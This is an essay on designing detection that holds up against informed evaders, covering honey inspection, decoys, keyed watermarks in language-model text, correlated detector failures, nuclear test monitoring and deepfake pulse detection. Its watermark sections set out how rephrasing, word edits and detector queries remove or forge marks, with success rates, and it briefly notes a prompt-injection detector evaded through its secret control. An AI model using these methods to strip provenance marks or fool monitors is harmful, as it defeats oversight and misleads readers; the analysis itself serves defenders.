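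Evaders can usually try out the current version of a commercial detector before they submit, which limits what retraining achieves. At the prices Desai and colleagues report, checking a document of average length costs about 38 cents with Pangram and 3 cents with a general-purpose model. A university could keep old essays and run next year's detector on them, as a laboratory can retest stored samples. But it would also have to run the new detector on honest students' essays, which could produce false alarms.

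Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. To measure resistance to evasion, such audits would have to include people trying to beat the current version. The 4.9-point loss for Pangram 4 comes from existing collections of disguised text, so it does not measure how the detector would perform against a rewriting tool later tuned to defeat it.

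## What can stay secret when the method is public

Retraining a detector achieves less when evaders can try the new version before they submit anything. A tester would do better with a secret that holds even after the method is published and evaders have practised against the test. Cryptographers have long relied on such secrets. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The modern form of his principle is that a system should be secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know the method, and it is hard to replace. A key is easier to protect because it is a short value that only a few people hold, and they can pick another if it leaks.

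The honey inspectorate's threshold would make a poor cryptographic key because a producer can find it by trial and error. If he knows only that it lies between 1 and 3, he can submit a jar that should score 2 and learn from the verdict which half of the range to search next. Ignoring measurement noise, eight verdicts narrow the threshold to within 0.01, though a rough guess with a small margin would serve him almost as well. A cryptographic key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a guess with one wrong digit is no more useful than any other wrong guess.

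Hiding a number on a scale therefore gives little protection. A tester can instead hide which items the laboratory will examine, which items are decoys, or what the next set of controls will contain.

### Random inspection

Suppose the inspectorate announces that it will test 5% of all batches, chosen at random after bottling. Everyone knows the rate, the instrument and the threshold, and only the choice of batches is secret. A producer who dilutes one batch has a 95% chance of avoiding a test. If he dilutes 30, the chance that none is tested is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the inspectorate has a 79% chance of testing at least one.

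A single violation is unlikely to be caught, so deterring it depends mainly on the penalty. If diluting a batch earns the producer €1,000, which he forfeits if caught, the fine must exceed €19,000 for dilution to lose money on average. He can also reduce his risk of inspection by putting the same amount of syrup into fewer batches. If he uses three, the chance that at least one is inspected is only 14%, although the laboratory should find the heavier dilution easier to detect.

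The inspectorate has a 79% chance of catching him only if its test never misses. In the earlier example, the laboratory flagged 84% of untreated diluted jars and 16% of treated ones. At those rates, and if errors on different batches are unrelated, the chance of catching him at least once in 30 batches is 72% without the treatment and 21% with it. A random draw keeps secret which batches will be tested, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. It would not have helped at all against Volkswagen's software, because any car the regulator picked would have detected that it was on test rollers.

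The draw also has to come after the producer can no longer change his honey. If he knew before bottling which batches the laboratory would examine, he would keep those pure and dilute the rest.

### Decoys

A decoy is an item planted by the tester, and only the tester knows its true state. For example, a company that bottles honey for many beekeepers may be adding syrup. Inspectors send it 20 drums of pure honey under the names of real beekeepers, then test the jars that come back. Even if the company knows all this, it has no safe way to cheat unless it can tell the planted drums from the others.

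If he has a 90% chance of recognising each decoy, he has only a 12% chance of recognising all 20, so the inspectorate will probably get its evidence. If he has a 99% chance with each decoy, his chance of recognising all 20 rises to 82%. He can also leave alone any drum he is unsure about, but then he sells less syrup.

In *Trinetra.Q*, Sipani (2026) found a similar pattern for quantum computers, which customers rent over the internet. A malicious program in the machine's control software could slightly alter a customer's results. Because quantum computers make random errors, a customer who checks one result against a known answer has to tolerate some deviation. In Sipani's simulation, the tolerance was 10%, and tampering of 3% went unnoticed. The customer then mixed in 40 decoy calculations with known answers and pooled their deviations. With tampering, the pooled deviation was 49 times its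 standard error, far more than chance would produce. Without tampering, it was close to zero.

Sipani also recorded noise from real quantum processors and added the tampering afterwards. On the two less noisy machines, tampering of 1% to 5% produced deviations of 26 to 143 standard errors. In a model where the attacker tried to recognise decoys, detection worked when the attacker was up to about 90% accurate, and failed only as that accuracy approached 99%.

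Nobody in this work tried to build a program that recognises the decoys, so we don't know what accuracy a real attacker would reach. Sipani argues that the defender controls how well the decoys blend in. That may be optimistic, because a decoy needs a known answer, and customers rent quantum computers largely for problems they cannot solve otherwise. The simulated decoys used five qubits, few enough for an ordinary computer to compute the answer. A customer with a much larger problem would need decoys that look just as large.

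The secret also has to stay out of the evader's reach during the test. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that a secret control did not protect known-answer detection of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a language model reads) from evasion, because the detector processed the secret and the suspect text together.

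### New controls

Schools have long published the method of an exam while keeping its controls secret. Students know the syllabus, format and pass mark, but not the questions. Each set of questions works as a key the school can use once, and writing a new set takes far less work than designing a new exam. This secrecy works well because there are many possible questions, and a student who can answer all of them knows the subject.

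New controls help less when evaders can predict them or when one evasion works against all of them. If a dairy laboratory had changed its protein threshold every week, the milk dealers could still have passed by adding more melamine. New exam questions, by contrast, work because students can't answer them by memorising the old answers.

### How a keyed watermark is made and tested

Text watermarking is the detection method closest to having a true cryptographic key. It has recently come into wide use because the European Union has required AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026.

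A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number decides which word the model uses, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match those it would have produced.

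Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, describe a common version. For each candidate, the program computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding words. If the model gives that candidate probability *p*, the program picks the candidate with the highest value of

*r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose "grey" has a probability *p* of 0.6 and gets *r* = 0.3, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets *r* = 0.7. The values of *r*^(1/*p*) are 0.13 and 0.41, so the program writes "overcast". Over many different contexts, the program still picks "grey" 60% of the time, so the watermark doesn't make either word more common. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, uses a different rule based on the same principle.

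The detector recomputes *r* for every token and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). In text written without the key, each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*, so a token chosen from two equally likely candidates adds 1.5 on average. A token that had no alternative still adds 1. An unmarked text of 360 tokens therefore scores about 360, and exceeds roughly 420 only once in a thousand times. A marked text of the same length needs about 120 choices between two equally likely tokens for its expected score to reach that level. Short or factual passages offer fewer such choices, which is why Anthropic warns that they are harder to detect.

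A provider can publish all of this except the key. *Text Watermarking* (2026), a blog post, explains that "all they have to keep secret is the PRNG seed", the starting value of the random number generator. OpenAI plans to open-source its own system, textGrain, but restrict access to the detector, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*.

Replacing a leaked key is more complicated than Kerckhoffs's principle implies, because texts already in circulation keep the old mark, so the provider has to go on testing with every key it has used. Testing with ten keys, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

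### What the key does not protect

Reading an enciphered message requires the key, but removing a watermark from a text does not, because replacing words destroys the mark whether or not the editor knows which ones carried it. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* reports OpenAI's own figures for textGrain. The detector found the mark in 92% of unedited texts, in 66% after an editor replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and in 17% after changes to a quarter of the words.

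The key does protect against forgery, which means putting the mark on text the model did not write. A forger might do this to make a company's AI seem responsible for a defamatory article. He has to produce a pattern he cannot see, and without the key or a detector he has little information about it.

Both providers currently limit who can run the test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions. OpenAI admits only approved researchers and expert organisations, and says one reason is that the watermark is unreliable on short or edited text. For images and audio, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) points to checking tools that anyone can use.

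Another reason researchers usually give for keeping detectors private is that evaders could practise on them. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) estimates that, for a program file with 10 to 30 alterable places, the number of yes-or-no queries needed to remove the mark is roughly proportional to the number of places. Hiding the key cryptographically during the check does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the verdict.

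### What access to the detector is worth

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much such access helps. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from an online forum. An attacker tried to make the detector miss the watermark in the removal experiments, and to make it find one in 1,000 human-written answers in the forgery experiments. The detector's threshold allowed a 0.1% false alarm rate.

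The attacker either had another language model rephrase the whole text or replaced about a tenth of the words. He had one of three levels of access to the detector: none, a yes-or-no answer, or the score of every token. The table gives his success rates when the watermark described above used a single key.

| Attack | No access | Yes-or-no answer | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
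| Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |

Rephrasing removed 70% of the marks even when the attacker knew nothing about the key and could not run the detector, so keeping the detector private offers only limited protection. Access to the detector's yes-or-no answers raised the figure to 81% because the attacker could try several versions and keep the first that passed. Stopping at that version also kept his final text slightly closer to the original. Each attempt required one query, and a provider could limit the number of queries.

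A yes-or-no answer from the detector barely helped forgers, who succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the four watermarks in this comparison. An ordinary human text is far from the threshold, so the detector still returns no after almost any small change, and the forger can't tell whether the change helped. Full scores show him whether it did, and with them forgery succeeded up to 79% of the time on one of the other watermarks. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector.

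Many commercial detectors show a percentage, which gives more information than a yes or no. Milis and colleagues also consider a detector that returns a single figure for the whole text, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. They find this about as exploitable as full scores, because an attacker can compare the figures for two versions of a text, though this takes at least twice as many queries. A public checking tool is therefore considerably safer if it gives only a yes or no.

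The 70% probably understates what an attacker can do without access, since the rephrasing model was small and nobody had trained it for this purpose. Milis and colleagues cite a rewriting model that evaded every watermark its developers tested, without using a detector. However, they measured damage to the text by its similarity to the original, which might miss an altered name or number.

The strength of the mark also varies between models. In 100-token passages, a detector using two keys found 58% of Qwen's marks but only 6% of Gemma-3-4B's at the same randomness setting, because Gemma's word choice varies less. The researchers had to make Gemma's writing more random before they could compare attacks on the two models. An evader who uses a model with such a faint mark may not need to do anything if the text is short.

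### Splitting the key in two

Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys, one public and one private. Each time the model picks a token, the program randomly chooses which key to use. The provider releases a detector for the public key and keeps the private key secret. Outsiders can then test for the watermark themselves, while the provider can run a stronger test that combines the scores from both keys.

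The two scores should be about equal if nobody has tampered with the text, because each key shaped about half of the tokens. An attacker who works with the public detector changes mainly the public score. The provider can look for the resulting imbalance,

*T* = *S*(public) − *S*(private).

Forgery makes *T* unusually high and removal makes it unusually low. To judge what counts as unusual, the provider takes the difference between the two scores at each token. In an untouched text, each difference is equally likely to favour either key, so the provider's program reverses the signs of these differences at random 50,000 times and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the real one. It reports tampering if this happens in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

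The provider applies this check after the combined test, looking for forgery if that test finds a watermark and for removal if it does not. In one example, the attacker had a model rephrase a person's answer about flat taxes with the help of the public scores. The result had a public score that an unmarked text would reach less than once in a million times. The combined test also found a watermark, but the private score had not risen with the public one. An untouched text would show such an imbalance only about twice in 10,000 times, so the provider would have recognised the forgery.

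#### An attacker who allows for the imbalance test

Milis and colleagues tested attackers who aimed to move the public score past its threshold by a margin large enough to satisfy the combined test too, but small enough to avoid a conspicuous gap between the keys. The next table gives net success, the share of texts that got the wrong verdict from the combined test and then passed the imbalance test. The word edits changed up to about a fifth of the words, and the last column gives the best result from three margins.

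| Attack | No access | Full public scores, imbalance test ignored | Full public scores, imbalance test allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82% | 63% | 99% |
| Removal by word edits | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | about 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Forgery by word edits | about 0% | 19% | 45% |

An attacker who pushed the public score as far as possible usually did worse at removal than one who had never seen the detector. The exception was light editing, where changing a tenth of the words with the public scores available raised net removal from 7% to 32%.

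The careful attacker did better, especially at forgery. At the most successful margin, 70% of the forged texts passed the combined test and the imbalance test caught 36% of those, for a net success rate of 45%. With a larger margin, more forgeries passed the combined test, but the imbalance test caught two thirds of them, and net success fell to 29%. The forger would have trouble finding the best margin in practice because he never sees the provider's verdict.

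Milis and colleagues conclude that the liability a public detector creates is real but bounded. That seems to understate the liability when the detector reveals full scores. At the margin that gave the forger 45%, 99.9% of the forged texts passed the public detector. A newspaper that used only the public tool would blame the provider for nearly all of them. The provider could deny writing those that failed its own tests, but the denial would depend on a key that outsiders cannot inspect. Milis and colleagues suggest giving trusted partners, such as regulators and social media platforms, access to the full test, which would help if readers trust those partners.

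The conclusion is much better supported for a public detector that only answers yes or no. Forgery remained close to chance with this access, even when the researchers published every key's verdict. Access did not make removal by word edits more successful when the limit on edits was the same, although it sometimes helped slightly for a given amount of damage to the text.

Splitting the key also has drawbacks for honest users. The public detector uses only half of the signal, so it missed 9% of untouched watermarked answers, while the combined test missed 1.7%. Either of the provider's two tests can flag an unmarked text, which roughly doubles the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The protection varies by language too. After word edits guided by the public scores, 64% of Hindi texts but only 1% of English ones lost the mark and passed both tests, though the experiment had only about 70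 texts in each language.

Neither half of the key is safe if outsiders can infer the pattern from the marked texts. In another experiment, attackers collected many watermarked texts and learned which words tended to follow which. They could forge most texts without disturbing the balance between the keys when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it depended on three. Keeping the detector private would not have stopped them, because they did not need it.

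### Two keys in the same text

The split key catches some attackers who concentrate on the public score, but it rarely catches one who rewrites the text without looking at any score. Before rephrasing, a typical watermarked answer had a public score that would arise by chance about once in six million and a private score that would arise once in ten million. Afterwards, the figures were about one in eight and one in ten. Rephrasing had weakened both signals by the same amount, almost erasing them, so the imbalance test flagged only 0.4% of the texts that had evaded the combined test.

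Each key and its detector form a separate channel. Someone who knows the public key cannot compute the private score, and in unmarked text the two scores are independent. But both keys leave their signals in the same words. When a rephrasing model replaces a word, it removes any signal that either key had put there, so rewriting makes both channels fail.

Milis and colleagues tried to make the two keys' scores respond differently to rewriting by having the public signal depend on a longer run of preceding words. Editing any word in that run destroys the signal, so ordinary rewriting lowers the public score faster than the private one and creates an imbalance. The imbalance test caught more rewritten texts as a result, but the combined test lost more detections than the imbalance test gained, because half of the combined signal had become so fragile.

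The code watermark by Choi and colleagues has the same limitation, although its channels are less alike. One part of the mark is in the style of variable names, and another is in choices between equivalent expressions, such as *a* < *b* and *b* > *a*. Changing either part leaves the other intact. Across 1,750 program files, the detector still identified the source 97.6% of the time after eight variables were renamed. But if another language model rewrites the whole program from a description of what it does, that model generates both the names and the expressions anew. Choi and colleagues regard this as a barrier for every watermark that a provider adds to the form of finished code.

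Images can carry more varied signals than text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two marks on each generated image, a signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the pixels. A screenshot discards the note, but the watermark can survive it. By contrast, rephrasing an essay removes both halves of a split key in one step.

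## What makes two detection channels independent

People who recommend adding a second detector use "independent" in three senses, and whether the two halves of a split watermark key qualify depends on which sense is meant.

Two detection channels can be independent in three senses. They may use different media, as when an inspectorate tests the honey in a jar and also reads the producer's sugar delivery records. Their errors may be statistically independent, so that a miss on one channel does not change the chance of a miss on the other. Or they may be independent under attack, meaning that no single action within the evader's means makes both signals look clean while letting him keep what he wants. An informed evader threatens only independence under attack, which neither of the other two properties guarantees.

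Suppose the laboratory designed its chemical test to detect cane sugar. A producer who switches to rice syrup may get a lower score, and his recorded sugar deliveries will also fall, so a single switch can defeat both the test and the delivery records.

Suppose the laboratory also counts pollen grains, because syrup contains none and adding it to honey lowers the count. The score and the pollen count might make unrelated errors on ordinary diluted honey. But if a specialist sells an imitation syrup that has a low score and added pollen, a producer can evade both tests by buying that syrup.

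Channels with correlated errors can still be independent under attack. If the same tired technician runs both tests on Friday afternoons, the tests will tend to miss the same jars. But a producer who cannot choose the testing day still has to evade the score and the pollen test separately.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) traces some of the confusion about the word "independent" to early research on reliable software. Researchers wrote of independent teams building independent programs, in the hope that the programs would fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal definition, and keeping the teams apart does not ensure it.

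### What a second channel is worth

If the inspectorate flags a jar whenever either test raises an alarm, a diluted jar escapes only if both tests miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The joint miss rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to language model defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and point out that it is exact only when both detectors examine the same input. It no longer applies if one detector alters the input before the other receives it.

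The honey test with a threshold of 2 misses 15.87% of untreated diluted jars. If the pollen count misses the same share, and its misses are unrelated to the honey test's, both tests miss 2.5% of the jars. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.6, both miss 10.5%.

Using two tests also produces more false alarms. Each test flags 2.3% of pure jars, so if the false alarms are unrelated, the pair flags 4.5%. The inspectorate could get the same number of false alarms with the instrument alone by lowering its threshold from 2 to 1.7, and would then miss 9.7% of diluted jars. Adding a pollen count with unrelated errors works much better than lowering the threshold, but adding one whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the instrument's works slightly worse.

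The inspectorate could instead flag a jar only when both tests raise an alarm. If the tests' errors were unrelated, the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.05%, but the miss rate would rise to 29%. A producer could also avoid being flagged by defeating just one of the tests.

### Why separate detectors miss the same cases

Engineers have tested the assumption of independent errors most directly on software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method makes sense if different teams make different mistakes.

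For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

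Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

A second detector can add nothing to the first even when the correlation between their failures is only moderate. For example, a program from Virginia failed in 323 of a million cases and one from California in 936. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would probably never have failed together. In fact, the Californian program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginian one did, so it would have been useless as a backup. The correlation between their failures was still only 0.59, because it cannot reach 1 when one program fails more often than the other.

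The shared failures came from the problem itself. The specification called for comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Detectors could miss the same cases for the same reasons, especially if their developers tested them on the same examples.

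The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method is worthless. Littlewood and Strigini note that in experiments of this kind, systems with several versions were on average much more reliable than single programs, though less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misdescribing it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have now made extra versions cheap to produce. If one model writes all the versions, its habits could plausibly cause them to share faults.

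#### Easy cases and hard cases

Two detectors' errors can be correlated even if neither detector influences the other. Suppose 80% of diluted honey jars contain a syrup that each of two tests misses 5% of the time, and 20% contain one that each test misses 60% of the time. Each test misses 16% of diluted jars overall, so if their errors were independent, both tests would miss 2.6% of the jars. Because both do badly on the same syrup, they jointly miss 7.4%, almost three times as many, even if their errors are unrelated among jars with the same syrup.

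Littlewood and Strigini express this as

joint miss rate = *Q*ᴀ*Q*ʙ + cov(θᴀ, θʙ),

where *Q*ᴀ and *Q*ʙ are the overall miss rates of detectors A and B, and θᴀ and θʙ are their miss rates on each particular kind of case. The covariance is positive if both detectors find the same kinds difficult. It can also be negative. Suppose the inspectorate replaces the pollen count with a test that misses 20% of jars with the common syrup and none with the rare one. That test also misses 16% overall, but together with the instrument it misses only 0.8%, which is better than independence.

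The two detectors with the lowest individual miss rates may not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each kind of case, which testers of computer intrusion detectors rarely did.

Measuring the rate of joint misses takes a lot of data when misses are rare. If two channels each miss one case in 1,000, independence predicts one joint miss in a million. A tester would need about three million real cases without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of such software.

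### When the evader chooses the case

These averages assume that diluters keep using the same mix of syrups. An informed producer will use whichever syrup gives him the best chance. Against the two tests that share a weakness, he picks the rare syrup and passes 36% of the time, up from an average of 7.4% before anyone adapted. His best choice against the complementary pair is the common syrup, which passes 1% of the time, up from 0.8%. Choosing detectors with different weaknesses therefore matters even more against informed evaders.

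He can also treat his honey. In the earlier single-channel example, a treatment raised the instrument's miss rate from 16% to 84%. If the pollen count's miss rate stays at 16% and the two tests' errors are unrelated, the joint miss rate is only 13%. If he also finds an equally effective treatment against the pollen count, the joint miss rate rises to 71%.

A clean verdict is worth €10,000 more to him than a flag. Treating the honey to pass only the instrument test is now worth about €1,100, because the pollen count still flags most of his jars. Treating it to pass both tests is worth about €6,800, the same as passing the instrument test was worth when it was the only one. If each treatment costs €4,000 a batch, he would have paid for one treatment when there was only one test, but he won't pay €8,000 for two. If the first treatment also fixes the pollen count, he will pay for it, because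 he can then pass both tests for €4,000.

A tester can measure independence under attack by how much extra effort an evader needs to defeat the second channel after defeating the first. If the extra effort is close to zero, the second channel offers little protection, whatever medium it uses. The second channel may also be harder to defeat after the first than it would be alone, because hiding one signal can strengthen the other. For example, athletes who split EPO into many tiny doses to avoid abnormal blood profiles gave the urine test more chances to detect the drug. To estimate the extra effort, a tester needs people who try to beat both channels at once, because correlations among unsuspecting subjects don't measure it.

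Whether two channels are independent depends on what the attacker can do. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find addresses and are spread around the world so that some survive if others fail. Attacking all 13 buildings takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. If each server has its own strong password, guessing them all is also about 13 times as hard as guessing one. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who gets into one can get into the other 12 with almost no additional effort, however far apart they are.

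Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, later modelled redundancy in terms of the attacker's effort. The number of channels is useful to a tester only with an estimate of that effort.

### How many channels must stay honest

If any single alarm leads to a flag, one channel that the evader cannot influence is enough to keep him at risk. But a competitor who wants an honest producer flagged also needs to corrupt only one channel. To protect against both, the inspectorate can require at least *k* alarms from *N* channels before flagging anyone.

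Suppose an opponent controls *q* channels and the others never make mistakes. He can frame an honest producer if *q* is at least *k*. He can protect a dishonest one if fewer than *k* channels remain outside his control, that is, if *N* − *q* is less than *k*. The inspectorate therefore needs *k* to be more than *q* but no more than *N* − *q*, which is possible only if

*N* ≥ 2*q* + 1.

With one corrupt channel it needs three in all, two of them honest. With two corrupt channels it needs five.

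Secure estimation, the study of how to work out a system's state from sensors that an attacker may control, has a more general version in which each sensor may reveal only part of the state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, credits Fawzi and colleagues with showing that the state can be recovered despite *q* corrupt sensors exactly when the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2*q* were removed. The reason for the factor of two is easiest to see when four sensors measure the same quantity and any two may be corrupt. If two read 10 and two read 20, the true value could be either.

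Al-Eryani applies this to a mobile phone network in which a monitor decides when to switch to a backup controller. Some of the monitor's data come from customers' phones, which an attacker can easily obtain, and some from counters inside the base station. In the example network, having three counters that no attacker could influence let the monitor tolerate six corrupt channels instead of two. The monitor could determine the state from those three alone, even if every channel that depended on phones was wrong. Protecting a few good channels may therefore help more than adding many that an attacker can influence.

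A monitor that only has to reach a verdict can also work with less information than one that has to reconstruct the full state. In the same study, a monitor without the three protected counters could tolerate one corrupt channel if it had to reconstruct the full state, two if it only had to recognise an outage in a particular cell, and three if it only had to judge the total load.

An attacker can control a channel without tampering with it. For example, a phone's owner can deliberately cause a bad connection, which the phone then reports accurately. The report is authentic, but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. The milk dealers controlled the nitrogen test in the same way, by changing what went into the laboratory's flask. When testers estimate *q*, they have to count every channel whose signal the attacker can change, and one action may change several.

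### Muffled explosions and missing gas

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring system, and CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases.

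The system covers several media, but its three kinds of wave sensor can fail for the same reason. They all respond to a sudden release of energy, so an explosion that passes little energy to its surroundings is faint on all of them. They also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large enough chemical one. After a seismic event in North Korea in 2017, CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explained that the organisation could classify the explosion as nuclear only once stations detected radioactivity from it in the air.

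A state could try to weaken the seismic waves by decoupling, or setting off the device inside a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock springs back instead of breaking. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that even full decoupling does not eliminate the waves, and that enlarging the cavity further does not help. For a one-kiloton explosion in salt, the report gives a cavity radius of about 25 metres, so the state would have to remove roughly 65,000 cubic metres of salt unnoticed. According to the National Academies, a state in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would also have to keep the explosion below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to hold the chance of detection by the international system at or below 10%.

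Both the United States and the Soviet Union tried decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that one such Soviet explosion escaped seismic observation outside the country. But decoupling does not contain the explosion's gas. In hard rock, Kitov notes, vaporised material may seep to the surface through cracks and reveal a test that seismic stations missed. A thick layer of salt could seal it in. The choice of site can therefore help a tester against both channels, even though one detects ground motion and the other detects escaped material. Only some regions have suitable salt, which narrows the search, and Kitov suggests applying more sensitive seismic methods there.

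#### What the North Korean tests revealed

North Korea has declared six nuclear tests, and CTBTO says its system detected all of them. Detection of radioactive xenon gas was less dependable. After the October 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of xenon-133. CTBTO reports that more than 60 seismic stations recorded the May 2009 test, but Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reports that monitoring stations found no xenon. After the February 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the site, detected two xenon isotopes. CTBTO (2013) announced that finding ten weeks after the explosion.

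The Congressional Research Service report *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* mentions an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material in 2009. Possible reasons include lessons from the 2006 test, a more powerful device and luck. The report also considers the possibility that the explosion was not nuclear. Seismic signals showed that there had been an explosion, but proving that it was nuclear also required detecting radioactive gas, so the failure to detect any left room for doubt.

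If larger explosions do contain their gas better, the two channels complement each other, because the tests least likely to leak gas also produce the strongest seismic signals. However, North Korea announced its tests, so they are better evidence of how often gas escapes than of how the system would perform against a state that wanted to hide its tests.

The United States alleges that China did this on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day. An American official placed it at China's test site, about 720 kilometres away, and considered it almost certainly an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR that the ratio of different waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from only one station and could have had a natural cause (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).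 China denies the accusation.

The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said that it could not determine their cause from these data alone. They were far below the level at which it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test, which is about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. Kitov searched three days of data with a method that compares new signals with those of known events. The method found 30 events in the region, mostly at times and places that suggested mining or other industry, and did not identify a test among them. A more sensitive detector also finds more events that are not nuclear tests, and analysts then have to explain them.

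On 30 September 2026, American researchers set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve the detection of decoupled, or muffled, explosions. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that they also used radioactive tracers, presumably to study how gas escapes and how the ground shakes. Unlike separate tests of seismometers and gas detectors, recording both signals from the same muffled explosion could show how much a single precaution weakens both channels.

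### A heartbeat in a fake face

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which changes its colour very slightly. Viewers of a video don't notice this, but software can recover the pulse by averaging the colour over the face. Deepfakes are videos in which software has replaced or altered someone's face. Several research groups proposed detecting them by their missing pulse, assuming that the software copied a face's appearance but lost signals as subtle as the colour changes from blood flow.

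A study published in 2025 found that this assumption no longer holds. Co-author Peter Eisert told BBC Science Focus that a pulse can pass from the original video of a real person into the fake. The researchers filmed 12 people in a studio and measured the pulse of some of them with sensors on the body. They then used face-swapping software to put other faces on the recordings, without trying to preserve the pulse. In genuine videos, the pulse recovered from the footage differed from the measured one by an average of 1.8 beats per minute. In fakes from two programs, it differed from the pulse of the person originally filmed by an average of 1.9 and 3.2 beats per minute.

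A pulse detector reads the colours of pixels, so it depends on the same video that other detectors search for visual flaws. The pulse had seemed to offer a second channel because it comes from the body, but face-swapping software copies small changes in skin colour along with the movements of the face. Improving the video can therefore improve both signals at once. A sensor on the speaker's finger would measure the pulse without relying on the video, but a viewer who receives a finished video cannot attach one.

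Some of the earlier detectors may not have measured a pulse. One separated real videos from fakes better using colour changes faster than 280 a minute, well above a normal heart rate, than using changes at the rate of a heartbeat. It was probably reacting to noise or flaws in the image, as other deepfake detectors do. Two detectors can therefore appear to measure different things and still depend on the same defect.

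The 2025 experiment used good lighting and people who sat fairly still. The software recovered a plausible pulse less reliably from older public collections of compressed videos, both genuine and fake. That may explain why pulse-based detectors once seemed to work.

Eisert's team wants to measure how blood flow varies across the face, a pattern that current fakes do not reproduce realistically. In a preliminary test, a detector based on this pattern ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video 87% of the time. The detector still uses only the video's pixels, and the researchers expect that forgers may learn to imitate the pattern.

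## Testosterone testing, where each new signal was answered

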